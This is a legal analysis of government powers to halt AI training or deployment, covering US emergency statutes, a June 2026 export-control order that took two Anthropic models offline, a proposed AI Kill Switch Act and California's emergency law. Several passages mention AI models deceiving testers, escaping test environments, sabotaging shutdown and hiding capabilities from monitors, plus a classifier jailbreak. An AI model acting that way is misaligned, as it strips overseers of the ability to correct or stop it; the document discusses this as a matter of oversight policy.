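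The ruling leaves some room for a halt order. The Court objected that Congress had listed nine powers and left tariffs out. "Prevent or prohibit" is on the list, and the Court gave blocking imports and prohibiting transactions as examples of what the Act permits. An order forbidding the use of certain chips would therefore have a basis in the Act's text.

The US Supreme Court also described the powers listed in IEEPA as ways of sanctioning foreign actors or "controlling domestic actors engaged in foreign commerce". The government could cite this phrase to argue that the Act can bind an American company. A developer would answer that training a model in an American data centre is not foreign commerce, even if the company sells other models abroad. The Court did not need to settle how far the Act applies to domestic companies, so neither side should rely heavily on the phrase.

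Roberts also wrote that the major questions doctrine has no exception for emergency laws, quoting a warning from *Youngstown* that emergency powers "tend to kindle emergencies". Only Justices Neil Gorsuch and Amy Coney Barrett joined this part of his opinion, so it is not binding. The three liberal justices reached the same result by an ordinary reading of the text, and the three dissenters thought the doctrine should not apply in foreign affairs cases like this one. A president who wanted to halt a domestic training run might therefore lose some of the dissenters' votes as well.

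The tariffs also stayed in force for about a year before the Supreme Court ruled. The trade court rejected them in May 2025, but an appeals court suspended that ruling almost immediately. The TikTok ban never took effect. A company planning to defy an IEEPA order could not be sure whether its case would resemble the tariffs or the TikTok ban, and its executives would risk prison if they guessed wrong.

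### Section 706 of the Communications Act

Section 706, known as the president's internet kill switch, sets different conditions for the president's powers over radio and wire. JURIST's *No Congressional Approval Needed* (2025), a commentary on the president's power over communications, describes powers to take control of wire or radio facilities and to close stations during "wartime" or a "national emergency", which makes the section sound broader than it is.

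Section 706, which now appears in the US Code as *Title 47—Telecommunications § 606*, allows the president to close radio stations in a war, a threat of war, a disaster or any "other national emergency". He can close a "facility or station for wire communication" only if he proclaims "a state or threat of war involving the United States". The radio powers go back to a 1912 Act that allowed the government to take over or shut down stations, according to the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law. Congress added the present wire power in January 1942, weeks after Pearl Harbor. The congressional report on that change also limited the power to war or the threat of war.

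Data centres depend on cables, so the relevant power is the narrower one over wire communication. The Communications Act defines wire communication to include equipment and services "incidental to" sending signals. A data centre's network equipment probably qualifies, but the case for including its chips is weaker because they are mainly used for computing. If only the network equipment counts, the president could use this power to disconnect the data centre from outside networks, but not to stop a training run inside it.

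The president's power over radio probably doesn't allow him to ban AI training, even though chips give off weak radio waves. He can close certain devices that emit such waves, but only if they are suitable for guiding ships or aircraft from more than five miles away. He can also change the communications regulator's rules for any device that emits radio waves, and some of those rules cover computers. But he cannot make a change that the regulator itself could not make, and its authority over interference probably doesn't extend that far.

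In the training case, section 706 is of almost no use, because a company's refusal to pause is not a threat of war. In the deployment case, much depends on who, if anyone, is directing the agent. If intelligence agencies believed that a hostile state was using the model to shut down American hospitals, the president could proclaim a threat of war, and a judge would be reluctant to contradict him within 12 hours. He could then close the connections serving both American sites, but other tenants would lose their connections too, and the foreign site would keep running. If the attacker were a criminal gang, or if nobody were directing the agent, the proclamation would be much harder to defend.

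Another weakness is that the section itself caps a company's fine at $5,000, although an individual can go to prison for a year, or for 20 years if they intended to harm the United States or help a foreign country. The government must pay compensation if it takes control of a facility, but the section does not clearly require payment if it closes one. A 2012 executive order assigns these powers to the director of the White House science office once the president has made the necessary proclamation.

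### The Stafford Act

The Stafford Act, which presidents use after hurricanes, recognises two kinds of crisis. A "major disaster" is a natural catastrophe or a fire, flood or explosion from any cause. Few AI incidents would fit this definition. An "emergency" is much broader and covers any occasion on which the president decides that states need federal help to save lives, protect property and public health, or "lessen or avert the threat of a catastrophe".

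That wording could cover both test cases, including the training case, in which nobody has yet been harmed. A state governor normally has to ask for help first, but the president can act alone if the federal government has primary responsibility for the problem. The Act is therefore one of the easiest laws to trigger of those considered so far.

Under the Act, the president can direct federal agencies to use their existing powers, coordinate relief, and pay for equipment and staff, but he cannot order a developer to stop training or a cloud provider to switch off its chips. In the deployment case, he could use the Act to pay for generators, emergency medical teams and temporary hospital facilities. In the training case, he could use it to pay for states to prepare for an attack while the model continued to train.

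The COVID-19 pandemic showed this limit. On 13 March 2020, President Trump declared nationwide emergencies under both the Stafford Act and the National Emergencies Act. Federal money and supplies followed, but state governors and local officials ordered most of the business closures under state law.

### Whether emergency law would be enough in a true emergency

Mark and Scher (2025) are more optimistic. In *Governing AI R&D*, a paper on the constitutional limits of AI regulation, they write that "the Emergency Powers Act" may allow the government to restrict dangerous AI "in a true emergency". They mention this in passing while arguing for a licensing system to prevent such emergencies.

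It is impossible to establish which law the paper refers to as the "Emergency Powers Act", because it gives no citation and no well-known federal statute has that name. Britain passed an Emergency Powers Act in 1920, but the paper is about American law. If the reference is to the National Emergencies Act, the claim is wrong, because that Act only makes available powers granted by other statutes. A more charitable guess is the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), whose name includes the same words with "Economic" added after "Emergency". IEEPA would support the claim only when the threat and the property had the necessary foreign links.

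Mark and Scher are more cautious in the rest of the paper. They conclude that no federal agency can currently control the training of frontier models, the release of their weights or public access to the models, and that Congress would have to create that authority. They consider relying on the Defense Production Act too risky in court.

Mark and Scher's strongest support for emergency action comes from due process law. The Constitution normally entitles a company to a hearing before the government takes its property, but the Supreme Court has allowed officials to act first when the public is in danger, as in a 1908 case about a cold-storage company's spoiled food. Mark and Scher argue that courts would probably treat a dangerous AI model in the same way. This seems right, but it concerns only when the government may act. In the 1908 case, a city ordinance already allowed inspectors to destroy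 the food. A president who wanted to stop an AI model before a hearing would still need a law authorising him to do so.

They also address the free-speech objection that defeated the WeChat ban, arguing that the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms used to train a model and what people write with its help, but not the weights. Halting one training run would therefore raise a weaker speech claim than withdrawing a popular chatbot. If a judge treated the withdrawal as an advance ban on speech, the government might have to show that the model would surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable" harm. Failing hospitals would be good evidence of that, and much stronger than test results from a model that had harmed nobody.

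In a true emergency, the president could still order a halt to training or deployment, citing every statute that might apply, and the cloud provider would probably obey. A judge who had seen credible evidence of a catastrophe might also leave the order in place for a few days, even if the legal argument was weak. But this approach depends on people complying with an order that may be unlawful. It is least reliable when the developer owns its own chips and has already decided to fight the order.

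### The facts that would bring IEEPA closest

IEEPA comes closest to supporting a halt order. The Stafford Act is easier to trigger but gives no power over companies, and section 706 requires at least a threat of war. How close IEEPA comes depends on facts that neither test case specifies.

| Added fact | Training case | Deployment case |
|---|---|---|
| A foreign bank has a legal claim on the chips | Supplies a foreign interest in property, but no foreign threat | Helps with the machines the bank financed |
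| A foreign fund owns part of the developer | Arguable interest, but no foreign threat | Arguable interest; the attack may supply the threat |
| The developer has foreign customers | Little help, because they do not use this model | Supports cutting them off, but the exemption for information becomes the main obstacle |
| Foreign spies are trying to steal the weights | Supplies a foreign threat; supports locking up the weights more than stopping the run | Little help, because a copy is already abroad |
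| A foreign attacker is running the model on rented American machines | Does not arise | Supplies both links, and is the strongest case for an order |

If the attacker were foreign, the president could freeze their accounts and make the cloud provider and the colocation company stop serving them. If the incident counted as an attack on the United States, he could also confiscate their property, as President George W. Bush did with Iraqi government assets in 2003. Whether a cyber-attack would count is untested. These powers would not force the developer to withdraw the model from everyone else.

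The best available argument in the training case combines a foreign bank's claim on the chips with evidence that foreign spies were trying to steal the weights. The president could then block the use of the chips and the transfer of the weights while officials investigated. The order would have a reasonable chance of staying in force for the first 48 hours, though a court might well reject it later.

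These distinctions have little to do with how dangerous a model is. If two developers were training equally dangerous models in neighbouring buildings, the president might be able to freeze one developer's chips because a foreign bank had financed them, but not the other's.

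## The June 2026 order that took two Anthropic models offline

American officials have already halted the use of frontier models once, without declaring an emergency. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department issued an order under export-control law, which limits what American companies may send abroad or share with foreigners. Anthropic responded by switching off its two newest models for everyone that evening.

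### From release to redeployment

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. They share one underlying model, which is unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of organisations for defensive work. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public with classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that block risky requests.

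Researchers at Amazon, which has invested in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, found a way to get past those classifiers. According to Gizmodo's *Feds' Legal Basis for Ban on Anthropic's Most Powerful Models*, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, reportedly told officials, including Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, about the research.

At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick that required it, with immediate effect, to have a licence before exporting or transferring either model to any other country or to any "foreign person". That term covers foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic's own staff, unless they are lawful permanent residents. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to a Bloomberg report reprinted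 by News Times, *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Gizmodo reported that Anthropic had less than 90 minutes to comply.

Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so within hours it disabled both models for everyone. Its older models stayed online.

Anthropic's engineers met Commerce officials on 15 June, and talks continued daily. On 26 June Lutnick dropped the licence requirement on Mythos 5 for a list of "trusted partners" and their foreign employees, as Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* reported. Anthropic's foreign employees also regained access to Mythos 5, but the controls on Fable 5 stayed in place. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) announced the end of the controls on both models on 30 June. Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July, 19 days after the letter. Mythos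 5 went back to a set of American organisations while Anthropic negotiated wider access.

### What the government alleged and what Anthropic answered

The Commerce Department published no finding. The fullest statement of the government's case came from David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, whose account appears in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026). Sacks said that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had demonstrated a jailbreak, a technique for getting around a model's safeguards, and that it enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". He said officials asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and turned to export controls only after the company refused.

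Anthropic described a much smaller problem in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company said that the technique amounted to asking the model to read a particular body of code and fix its flaws. The flaws the model found were minor and already known. In later tests that supported this account, Anthropic found that several weaker models could identify the same vulnerabilities. In one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, and every model Anthropic tested could do the same, including Haiku 4.5, one of its smallest.

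Anthropic ran these tests itself, but more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts outside the company urged Lutnick to lift the restrictions, according to HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5* (2026). Anthropic also reported that researchers at the Commerce Department's AI testing centre considered both the old and the new safeguards extremely strong.

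On the public evidence, Anthropic has the stronger argument about this particular jailbreak, but officials may have had other evidence. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, mentions a single-source report that officials also feared a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic said nobody had raised the issue with it.

Hoefer identifies a disagreement, which better evidence would not settle, about when a government should restrict a model. Anthropic assumed it should do so only if the model adds to what an adversary can already do with other models. A government might instead restrict any model with a dangerous capability, on the grounds that nobody can take the capability back once it has spread. The second standard is easier to administer, but officials could use it against nearly every frontier model. Commerce never said which standard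 it was applying. Rozenshtein notes that the department reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar abilities, and that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, already in a dispute with Anthropic, celebrated the order. Without a published standard, it is hard to rule out that the government singled out a company it disliked.

### How one letter created a licence requirement

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department control exports of civilian goods, software and technology that also have military uses. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security does this through the Export Administration Regulations. Normally the bureau publishes a list of controlled items, and exporters check their products against it. But it can also send a company an "is informed" letter, a private notice that a particular export now needs a licence. The requirement takes effect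 immediately, without public consultation.

The bureau has used these letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chip-making equipment to China, but before June it had never used one to control access to an AI model, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026). The published list had no suitable entry for officials to use. A rule from the last days of the Biden administration would have added model weights, but the Trump administration dropped it in May 2025.

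Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes the two provisions that Lutnick's letter relied on. Section 4817(b)(1) of the Act allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the regulations allows a licence requirement when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military-intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia.

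Both provisions are about risk, so officials did not have to show that anyone had been harmed or that an attack was imminent. Their trigger is therefore easier to meet than those in the British emergency statute or IEEPA, the main American sanctions law.

### Whether using a hosted model is an "export"

Anthropic's customers use Fable 5 by sending requests over the internet to servers that Anthropic controls, and they never receive a copy of the model. The order's legality depends largely on what, if anything, Anthropic exports when customers use the model this way.

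Rozenshtein considers three things that might count as the controlled export. The first is the model weights, which are the clearest example of controlled technology. They stay on the servers, so a control on weights alone would affect foreign employees who handle them and almost no customers. The second is the model's answers. The regulations define technology to include information needed to develop or use other controlled items, so working instructions for a cyber-attack could qualify. The third is access to the running model, and a ban on all foreign users seems to depend on this reading.

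It is also the weakest, because in 2009, 2011 and 2014 the bureau issued advisory opinions that treated remote use of software as outside the export rules if the user receives no technology or source code. Mayer Brown points out that companies have relied widely on these opinions and that the opinions were still on the bureau's website in June. In January the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would let the bureau regulate foreigners' remote access to controlled technology. The bill suggests that the bureau does not already have that power, although some of its sponsors may only have wanted to remove doubt.

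Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* adds an objection about foreigners inside the United States. Sharing technology with them counts as an export only if the company "releases" it, and the bureau said in 2016 that potential access alone is not a release. A customer who types a question sees an answer but not the model's weights, code or design.

The government's best reply is that a rival can copy much of a model's ability by asking it huge numbers of questions and training another model on the answers. Anthropic has complained that Chinese laboratories do this. But the essay persuasively counters that the regulations don't treat sharing the version of a program that runs on a computer with a foreigner in the United States as an export, even though engineers can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it.

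Loveless (2026), an export lawyer, defends the order in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, starting from the fact that export controls have always covered intangible technology and software. This fact supports controlling the model's weights, but it does not show that a customer who uses the model has received them.

Rozenshtein calls the legal authority "plausible" and the Harvard essay calls it "novel and uncertain", but their assessments are closer than those words suggest. Rozenshtein is most confident about controls on the weights, considers controls on dangerous answers arguable, and says a ban on all foreign access would need evidence that Anthropic's safeguards were inadequate. If a court had ruled on the order as written, the government would probably have had the harder case.

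### Interim controls, published software and free speech

**The interim control.** In their *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), four members of Congress from both parties asked Lutnick on 18 June whether the department had followed the Act's process for identifying an emerging technology, which involves other agencies and public notice. The Act lists informing a person that a licence is required as one kind of interim control, but the technology must first have gone through that process. There is no public sign that Fable 5 or Mythos 5 had. The government could argue that an earlier finding about AI in general was enough, or rely on the military-intelligence provision alone.

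That second provision does not fit the order well either. It concerns a short list of countries, whereas the order covered every foreign person in the world. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported abilities gave officials a factual basis for worrying about foreign military intelligence, but finds no precedent for a licence requirement that broad. Officials could reply that a spy from a listed country can easily pose as a citizen of another country, such as Canada.

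The regulations exempt software that its owner has already made widely available to the public. The Harvard essay considers this a plausible defence for Anthropic, since anybody could subscribe to Fable 5. However, Anthropic sold access to a service and did not hand out the model. The company could reply that if access does not count as releasing the model, nothing left the country, and if it does, Anthropic had already released the model to the public. Anthropic could not use this argument for Mythos 5, which was available only to selected organisations.

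A licence requirement for software can restrict free speech. In a 2000 case about exporting encryption programs, an appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code. Fable 5 also produced text and code for hundreds of millions of people. According to the essay, the export regulations have no equivalent of IEEPA's exemption for informational materials, which helped defeat the TikTok ban. That may understate Anthropic's position, because section 4813 of the Export Control Reform Act bars the department from controlling items that IEEPA's exemptions protect. The government would answer that the exemption does not cover some items already under export control.

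No judge had ruled on any of these questions by the time the controls ended. Legion LegalTech, an American company that used Fable 5 and has employees in Canada, sued on 23 June. Its complaint included the argument about informational materials, and The Next Web (2026) reported that the company planned to seek an injunction. Commerce lifted the controls a week later, which probably left little for a court to decide.

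### A fast halt that depended on nationality

The order is strong evidence that governments can stop an AI model within hours. The whole process took about three days from Fable 5's release, and the last step took an evening. In the deployment case, a similar letter could take the developer's own service offline well within the 12-hour limit.

However, the halt was easy because the order had one obvious recipient, the models ran on machines that Anthropic or its cloud partners controlled, the company obeyed, and nobody was using a stolen copy.

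An export-control letter, like an IEEPA order, would be less effective against a licensee that serves only American customers, because the licensee can run its modified copy without exporting anything. American export rules follow controlled items abroad, so they can require a licence before the foreign provider passes the weights to somebody else. Running a copy the provider already has is harder to describe as a transfer. Commerce could still threaten to cut the provider off from American chips, much as the president could under IEEPA.

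Export law gives the government almost no power over training. A developer that trains a model in an American data centre and keeps the weights there isn't sending anything abroad. A letter could forbid the developer to copy the weights to another country and bar foreign researchers from working with them. The ban on foreign researchers might slow the project at a company with many foreign staff, but American staff could continue the run. Rozenshtein warns that such a ban could also exclude some of the people best able to fix a dangerous model.

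### If Anthropic had sorted its users, or refused

If Anthropic had been able to check nationality, it would have blocked foreigners and kept serving American citizens and permanent residents. The legal arguments for and against the order would have been the same. Whether the order would have worked depends on what officials feared. If the danger was that foreign intelligence services would use Fable 5, blocking foreigners would have dealt with much of it, although a spy could still have borrowed or stolen an American's account. If the danger was that anybody could turn the model into a cyber weapon, many possible attackers would have kept their access. If a model were acting against its developer's wishes, as in the worst AI scenarios, its users' nationality would hardly matter.

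The shutdown was therefore worldwide partly because of how Anthropic happened to check its customers, and a similar order might achieve less next time. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) advised AI companies to consider whether they need internal controls that check users' nationality. A company with such controls will be able to obey the next order without shutting down. Commerce could respond by asking for a complete withdrawal, but export law gives it no obvious way to stop Americans from using an American model in the United States.

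Refusing to comply would have tested the government more severely. The Export Control Reform Act's maximum penalties for a wilful violation match IEEPA's, including 20 years in prison. Anthropic had a particular reason to avoid prosecution, because it had filed confidentially to go public a few weeks earlier, at a valuation above $900 billion.

Lutnick's letter threatened penalties, and no official had to switch off a machine. If Anthropic had kept Fable 5 running, the government would have had to prosecute, ask a court for an order, or pressure the cloud companies that host the model. Those companies would probably have given in quickly, for the same reasons as in the Defense Production Act cases.

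Anthropic could also have gone to court first. Its arguments were good, but the Export Control Reform Act exempts most of the department's decisions from the usual law on challenging federal agencies. A company must therefore argue that officials plainly exceeded their powers or violated the Constitution, which is harder than showing that they made a poor decision. Cremean (2026) argues that courts will uphold agencies' export decisions. There is some reason to doubt that here, because controlling access to a hosted model is new. Still, a judge asked on a Friday night to override a national security order might well have left it in force over the weekend.

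If Sacks's account is right, Anthropic had already refused when officials asked it to fix or withdraw the model voluntarily, and it obeyed only when the request became an order. That month, OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, though it complained about doing so. Perez attributes the limited release to voluntary agreements between the company and the government. An executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June had set up a similar voluntary process for new frontier models. It gave nobody the power to order a halt and expressly did not authorise mandatory approval of new models.

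### The AI Kill Switch Act

Anthropic said that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but through a legal process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Dario Amodei, its chief executive, had called for such a power in an essay days before the letter arrived. LawAI, a research group that studies law and AI, also thought the episode showed the need for a federal framework with a sound legal basis.

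Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman who had signed the letter to Lutnick, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July with Nathaniel Moran, a Republican. They cited the Hugging Face break-in when they announced the bill, but Virtualization & Cloud Review's *Just Before Hugging Face Breach, AI Kill Switch Bill Was Introduced* (2026) reported that the draft was finished by 13 July, before the break-in became public. Lieu said the government needed "clear authority and process" to shut down rogue models, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026).

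The US House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) combines a duty to prepare with an emergency power. Companies would have to keep the technical ability to stop a model from running, cut off users and shut the model down. They would also have to report serious incidents to the Department of Homeland Security within 15 days, a deadline that would have been of little use in either test case.

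The emergency power begins when the Secretary of Homeland Security, after consulting the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence, decides that a "covered incident" has occurred. There are four kinds:

- sabotage of a lawful instruction to shut the model down, or interference with one;
- conduct its developer or operator did not intend that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage;
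- concealment by the model of a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
- a loss-of-control scenario, in which the model pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

The Secretary could then order any proportionate action, including a complete shutdown. The company would have to preserve the weights and records, notify users where practicable, and confirm that it had obeyed. Officials would check its compliance and report to Congress. The company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider and 60 days to challenge the order in a federal appeals court in Washington. Asking for reconsideration would not suspend the order, but the bill leaves the court free to suspend it.

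The Secretary could impose a penalty of up to $20 million a day for defying an order, but only after notice and a chance for a hearing. The bill creates no prison sentence of its own. The Attorney General could also sue when a violation was "about to occur" and obtain a court order, which is probably the more useful threat.

This is a much better legal basis for a halt than export law in several ways. The conditions are public, the users' nationality is irrelevant, and Congress would have approved the power in advance. But the trigger is narrower. In June, Commerce acted on a risk. Under the bill, something must already have happened, and it must have happened "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". (Red-teaming means deliberately attacking a system to find its weaknesses.)

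The bill also covers only models that cost over $100 million in computing power to develop, and only if the company offers the model to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. A model released this year earned nothing last year, so it could be covered only if officials treat it as part of an older product line.

| Situation | Are the company and model covered? | Has a covered incident occurred? |
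|---|---|---|
| The Fable 5 jailbreak | Doubtful, because the model was three days old | Probably not; researchers found a bypass, but no listed event followed |
| The Hugging Face break-in | Doubtful, at least for the unreleased research model | Arguable; it began inside a test, but the agents left the test environment |
| Training case | No; the model has no outside users and no revenue | No; it deceived its testers during tests |
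| Deployment case: the developer | Only if the model earned enough last year | Probably, if nobody intended the attack |
| Deployment case: the licensee | Probably not; a mid-sized firm is unlikely to earn $500 million from the model | Probably, but an order could not bind the licensee |

Homeland Security could fix some of this by lowering the revenue threshold or counting earnings differently. The bill would require it to update the definitions of covered companies and technology within 90 days of enactment and every year after that. The bill gives it no similar power over the definition of a covered incident, so Congress would have to remove the exclusion for testing.

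The reason for that exclusion is that developers test models to find out whether they deceive people or resist being shut down, and a company might test less if every alarming result risked a shutdown order. A narrower exclusion could protect ordinary testing but still allow an order when a model escapes the test environment, or when a company refuses to pause after seeing dangerous results. Allowing orders after an escape would cover the Hugging Face break-in, and allowing them after a refusal to pause would bring the bill much closer to the training case.

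The bill, now H.R. 9917, was still in the House Homeland Security Committee in late November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Lieu, whom House Democrats had elected caucus chair on 18 November, wanted Congress to pass the bill before the session ends in early January. Otherwise, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it in the new Congress. A broader AI oversight bill, the FRONTIER Act, was competing for attention, and its supporters had not agreed with Lieu on how far federal rules should override state ones.

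## California's Emergency Services Act and the call for a state shutdown power

States have emergency laws too, and California's is the most likely to matter for AI. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all have their headquarters there, and 32 of the world's top 50 private AI companies are in the state, according to the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026). Whether or not Congress passes the AI Kill Switch Act, the governor can already have an order hand-delivered to the people who run several leading developers.

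That order would rest on the *California Emergency Services Act* of 1970. SCOCAblog's *It's time to amend the Emergency Services Act* traces the Act's central wording to a state war powers act of 1943, when Californians feared a Japanese attack and legislators wanted an alternative to martial law.

### Whether an AI crisis counts as an emergency

The governor can proclaim a state of emergency when there are "conditions of disaster or of extreme peril" to people and property in the state. The Act lists causes such as fire, flood, epidemic, riot and drought, and ends the list with "other conditions". The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 532* (2018) added cyberterrorism, and the version in effect since January 2023 also includes an electromagnetic pulse attack.

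"Cyberterrorism" describes the deployment case well if a person is directing the attack. The Act's general definitions don't define the word, so a lawyer could argue that an agent acting on its own is not a terrorist. That probably wouldn't matter, because "other conditions" is very broad. The listed causes have so little in common that it is hard to say what the general words would exclude. In 2008 an appeals court upheld Governor Schwarzenegger's emergency proclamation over prison overcrowding, which is not on the list and had built up over years.

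The training case is harder, as it is under every law considered so far, but California's list helps by including the governor's warning of "an earthquake or volcanic prediction". The legislature therefore accepted that a forecast alone can create an emergency. The governor can also proclaim an emergency for an area that is only "likely to be affected". Governor Gavin Newsom did something similar in December 2024, when he proclaimed an emergency over bird flu although the virus had not spread between people in California.

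The obstacle is the Act's "combined forces" requirement, which legislators wrote with wildfires in mind. The conditions must be, or be likely to be, too large for any single city or county to control, and must require the combined forces of a mutual aid region, a group of counties that lend one another crews and equipment. A developer would argue that ending a training run doesn't require combined forces, because one technician could do it. The governor would reply that the peril is the harm the model would cause if it escaped, which no county could contain. It would be strange to read the Act as letting a governor prepare for a flood but not for a model's escape, though a judge would still want evidence that the model could cause harm on that scale.

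### What the governor could order

A proclamation takes effect as soon as the governor issues it in writing. Within the area it covers, the governor can use "all police power vested in the state", which means the state's general authority to protect health, safety and welfare. The governor's orders have the force of law and take effect immediately. The governor needs no legislative vote or second signature, so in either test case the paperwork could take less than an hour.

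The Act also directs the governor to prepare orders before an emergency "whenever practicable", and exempts those orders from the state's usual rule-making procedure. California could therefore draft a halt order now, leaving the company names blank. The governor can survey private facilities in advance too. A list of data centres and their tenants would be valuable in the deployment case, where officials could otherwise lose hours looking for the licensee. The September 2026 order did not direct officials to do either.

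If a company refused, the governor could "commandeer or utilize any private property or personnel" he considered necessary. This power is more useful for a halt than anything in the Defense Production Act, because "commandeer or utilize" suggests that the state can take possession of property without using it, so it could seize chips and leave them idle. The governor could also take the storage that holds the model weights, or require the cloud provider's technicians to carry out the shutdown. Highway Patrol officers, who have full police powers in the emergency area, could secure the building.

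The state must pay the reasonable value of any property it commandeers. Two weeks' rent on a large data centre would be expensive but easy to calculate. The value of a frontier model's weights would be much harder to agree on, particularly if the developer said it had lost its lead because of the delay. An order under the police power to stop the training run doesn't automatically require compensation, so a careful governor would issue one first and commandeer property only if the developer refused. The Act forbids the governor to commandeer newspapers, wire services, and radio or television stations. It doesn't list chatbot companies, though one might compare itself to a publisher.

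The penalties are weak. Under California Government Code section 8665, disobeying a lawful order is a misdemeanour, with a maximum fine of $1,000 and up to six months in jail. As in Britain, a court order is the stronger threat. If someone defies a court order to do something, a California judge can jail them until they comply, which suits cases where an executive could end the danger with one instruction.

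The Act sets no time limit on a state of emergency. The governor must end it at "the earliest possible date that conditions warrant", and the legislature can end it by a resolution that the governor cannot veto. All emergency orders lapse when it ends. California's COVID-19 emergency lasted almost three years. A governor could therefore keep a dangerous model stopped for much longer than a British minister could, as long as the legislature did not end the emergency.

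### How the courts treated the COVID-19 orders

The main ruling on how far these powers extend came from a dispute about voting. On 3 June 2020, Newsom ordered election officials to send every California voter a postal ballot for that November's election. James Gallagher and Kevin Kiley, two Republican members of the State Assembly, argued that he was rewriting the election code, which only the legislature can do.

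They sued on 11 June and won a temporary restraining order the next day, according to Midpage (2021). An appeals court cancelled it because of procedural defects. After a trial based on documents, the lower court declared Newsom's order void and barred him from using the Act to issue any order that made or changed statutory law. That injunction would have been a serious problem for a halt order, because a ban on a named training run looks a lot like a new law.

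In *Newsom v. Superior Court of Sutter Cnty* (2021), the California Court of Appeal reversed the lower court's decision. It held that the lower court had wrongly read the Act as prohibiting "quasi-legislative" orders in an emergency, meaning orders that work like legislation, and that the legislature had not unconstitutionally given away its own power. The California Supreme Court declined to hear the case that August, so the ruling stands (At the Lectern, *Supreme Court won't hear challenge to Governor's emergency powers*, 2021).

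A second case was closer to a halt order because it involved businesses that the state had restricted. Ghost Golf, a mini-golf company, challenged the Blueprint, which limited business activity according to local infection levels. Newsom rescinded the Blueprint on 11 June 2021, before an appeals court had decided whether to suspend it, so the court dismissed that appeal. The California Court of Appeal's *Ghost Golf, Inc. v. Newsom* recounts that the trial court then ruled for the state, holding that the Act authorised the Blueprint and that the postal-ballot ruling had already rejected the company's arguments.

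Some lawyers think the courts have been too generous to governors. SCOCAblog's *Does California still have a meaningful separation of powers doctrine* argues that the postal-ballot ruling shows how little remains of the rule against legislatures handing over their powers. Anyone worried about emergency powers becoming routine has reason to share that concern. Still, the rulings are about as favourable as a governor facing a dangerous model could hope for. No comparable ruling supports American presidents under the Defense Production Act or British ministers under the Civil Contingencies Act.

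However, the challengers won their first court order one day after suing. In the training case, a similar court order could let the developer reach its deadline even if an appeals court later cancelled that order. The governor's lawyers would therefore need to have their evidence ready for court when they served the governor's order.

### When the computers are in another state

In both test cases, the domestic machines are in the jurisdiction whose law is being tested, but in practice they are often elsewhere. One of OpenAI's largest data centres is in Abilene, Texas, and many developers rent chips in several states. Amazon and Microsoft, the two largest cloud providers, have their headquarters in Washington state.

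In an ordinary state of emergency, the governor's powers apply "within the area designated". The Act expressly lets him use his powers outside California only in a "state of war emergency", which begins when an enemy attacks the country or the federal government warns that an attack is probable or imminent. A developer would argue from this contrast that the powers stop at the state line in every other emergency. Even in a war emergency, a California statute could hardly oblige Texas to let California officers enter a building in Abilene.

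The governor can still give orders to people in California. If a San Francisco company were training a model in Texas, he could forbid its executives and engineers to continue the run from their offices. He would be regulating what they did in California, although the order would have effects in Texas.

| Where the training run is | Whom the governor could order | If they refused |
|---|---|---|
| Developer and data centre in California | Both companies | State officers could take over the data centre |
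| Developer in California, data centre in Texas | The developer's executives and staff | Jail or a court order for people in California, but no access to the machines without help from Texas |
| Developer in Texas, data centre in California | The cloud provider | State officers could take over the data centre, but the developer could restart from any copy elsewhere |
| Developer and data centre in Texas | Almost nobody | The governor would have to ask Texas or the federal government to act |

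The developer could also invoke the federal Constitution, which limits how far one state can burden trade between states. The leading recent case, *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), helps California. The US Supreme Court upheld the state's ban on selling pork from pigs kept in very small spaces, although nearly all the affected farms were in other states. The Court rejected the idea that a state law is invalid simply because its practical effects fall mostly elsewhere. It was more wary of laws that directly regulate transactions with no connection to the state. A training run directed from San Francisco is clearly connected to California, but a Texas company's run on Texas machines may have no connection beyond the danger it poses to the state.

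In the deployment case, at least some of the failing hospitals and utilities would have to be in California, because the Act requires peril within the state. The governor could then order the developer to withdraw the model, the cloud provider to stop running it, and the licensee to shut down its modified copy. His orders must be in writing, so he could not telephone companies one by one with new instructions, as a British official could. He could probably avoid most of that problem by issuing a written order that requires every operator in the state to obey a named agency.

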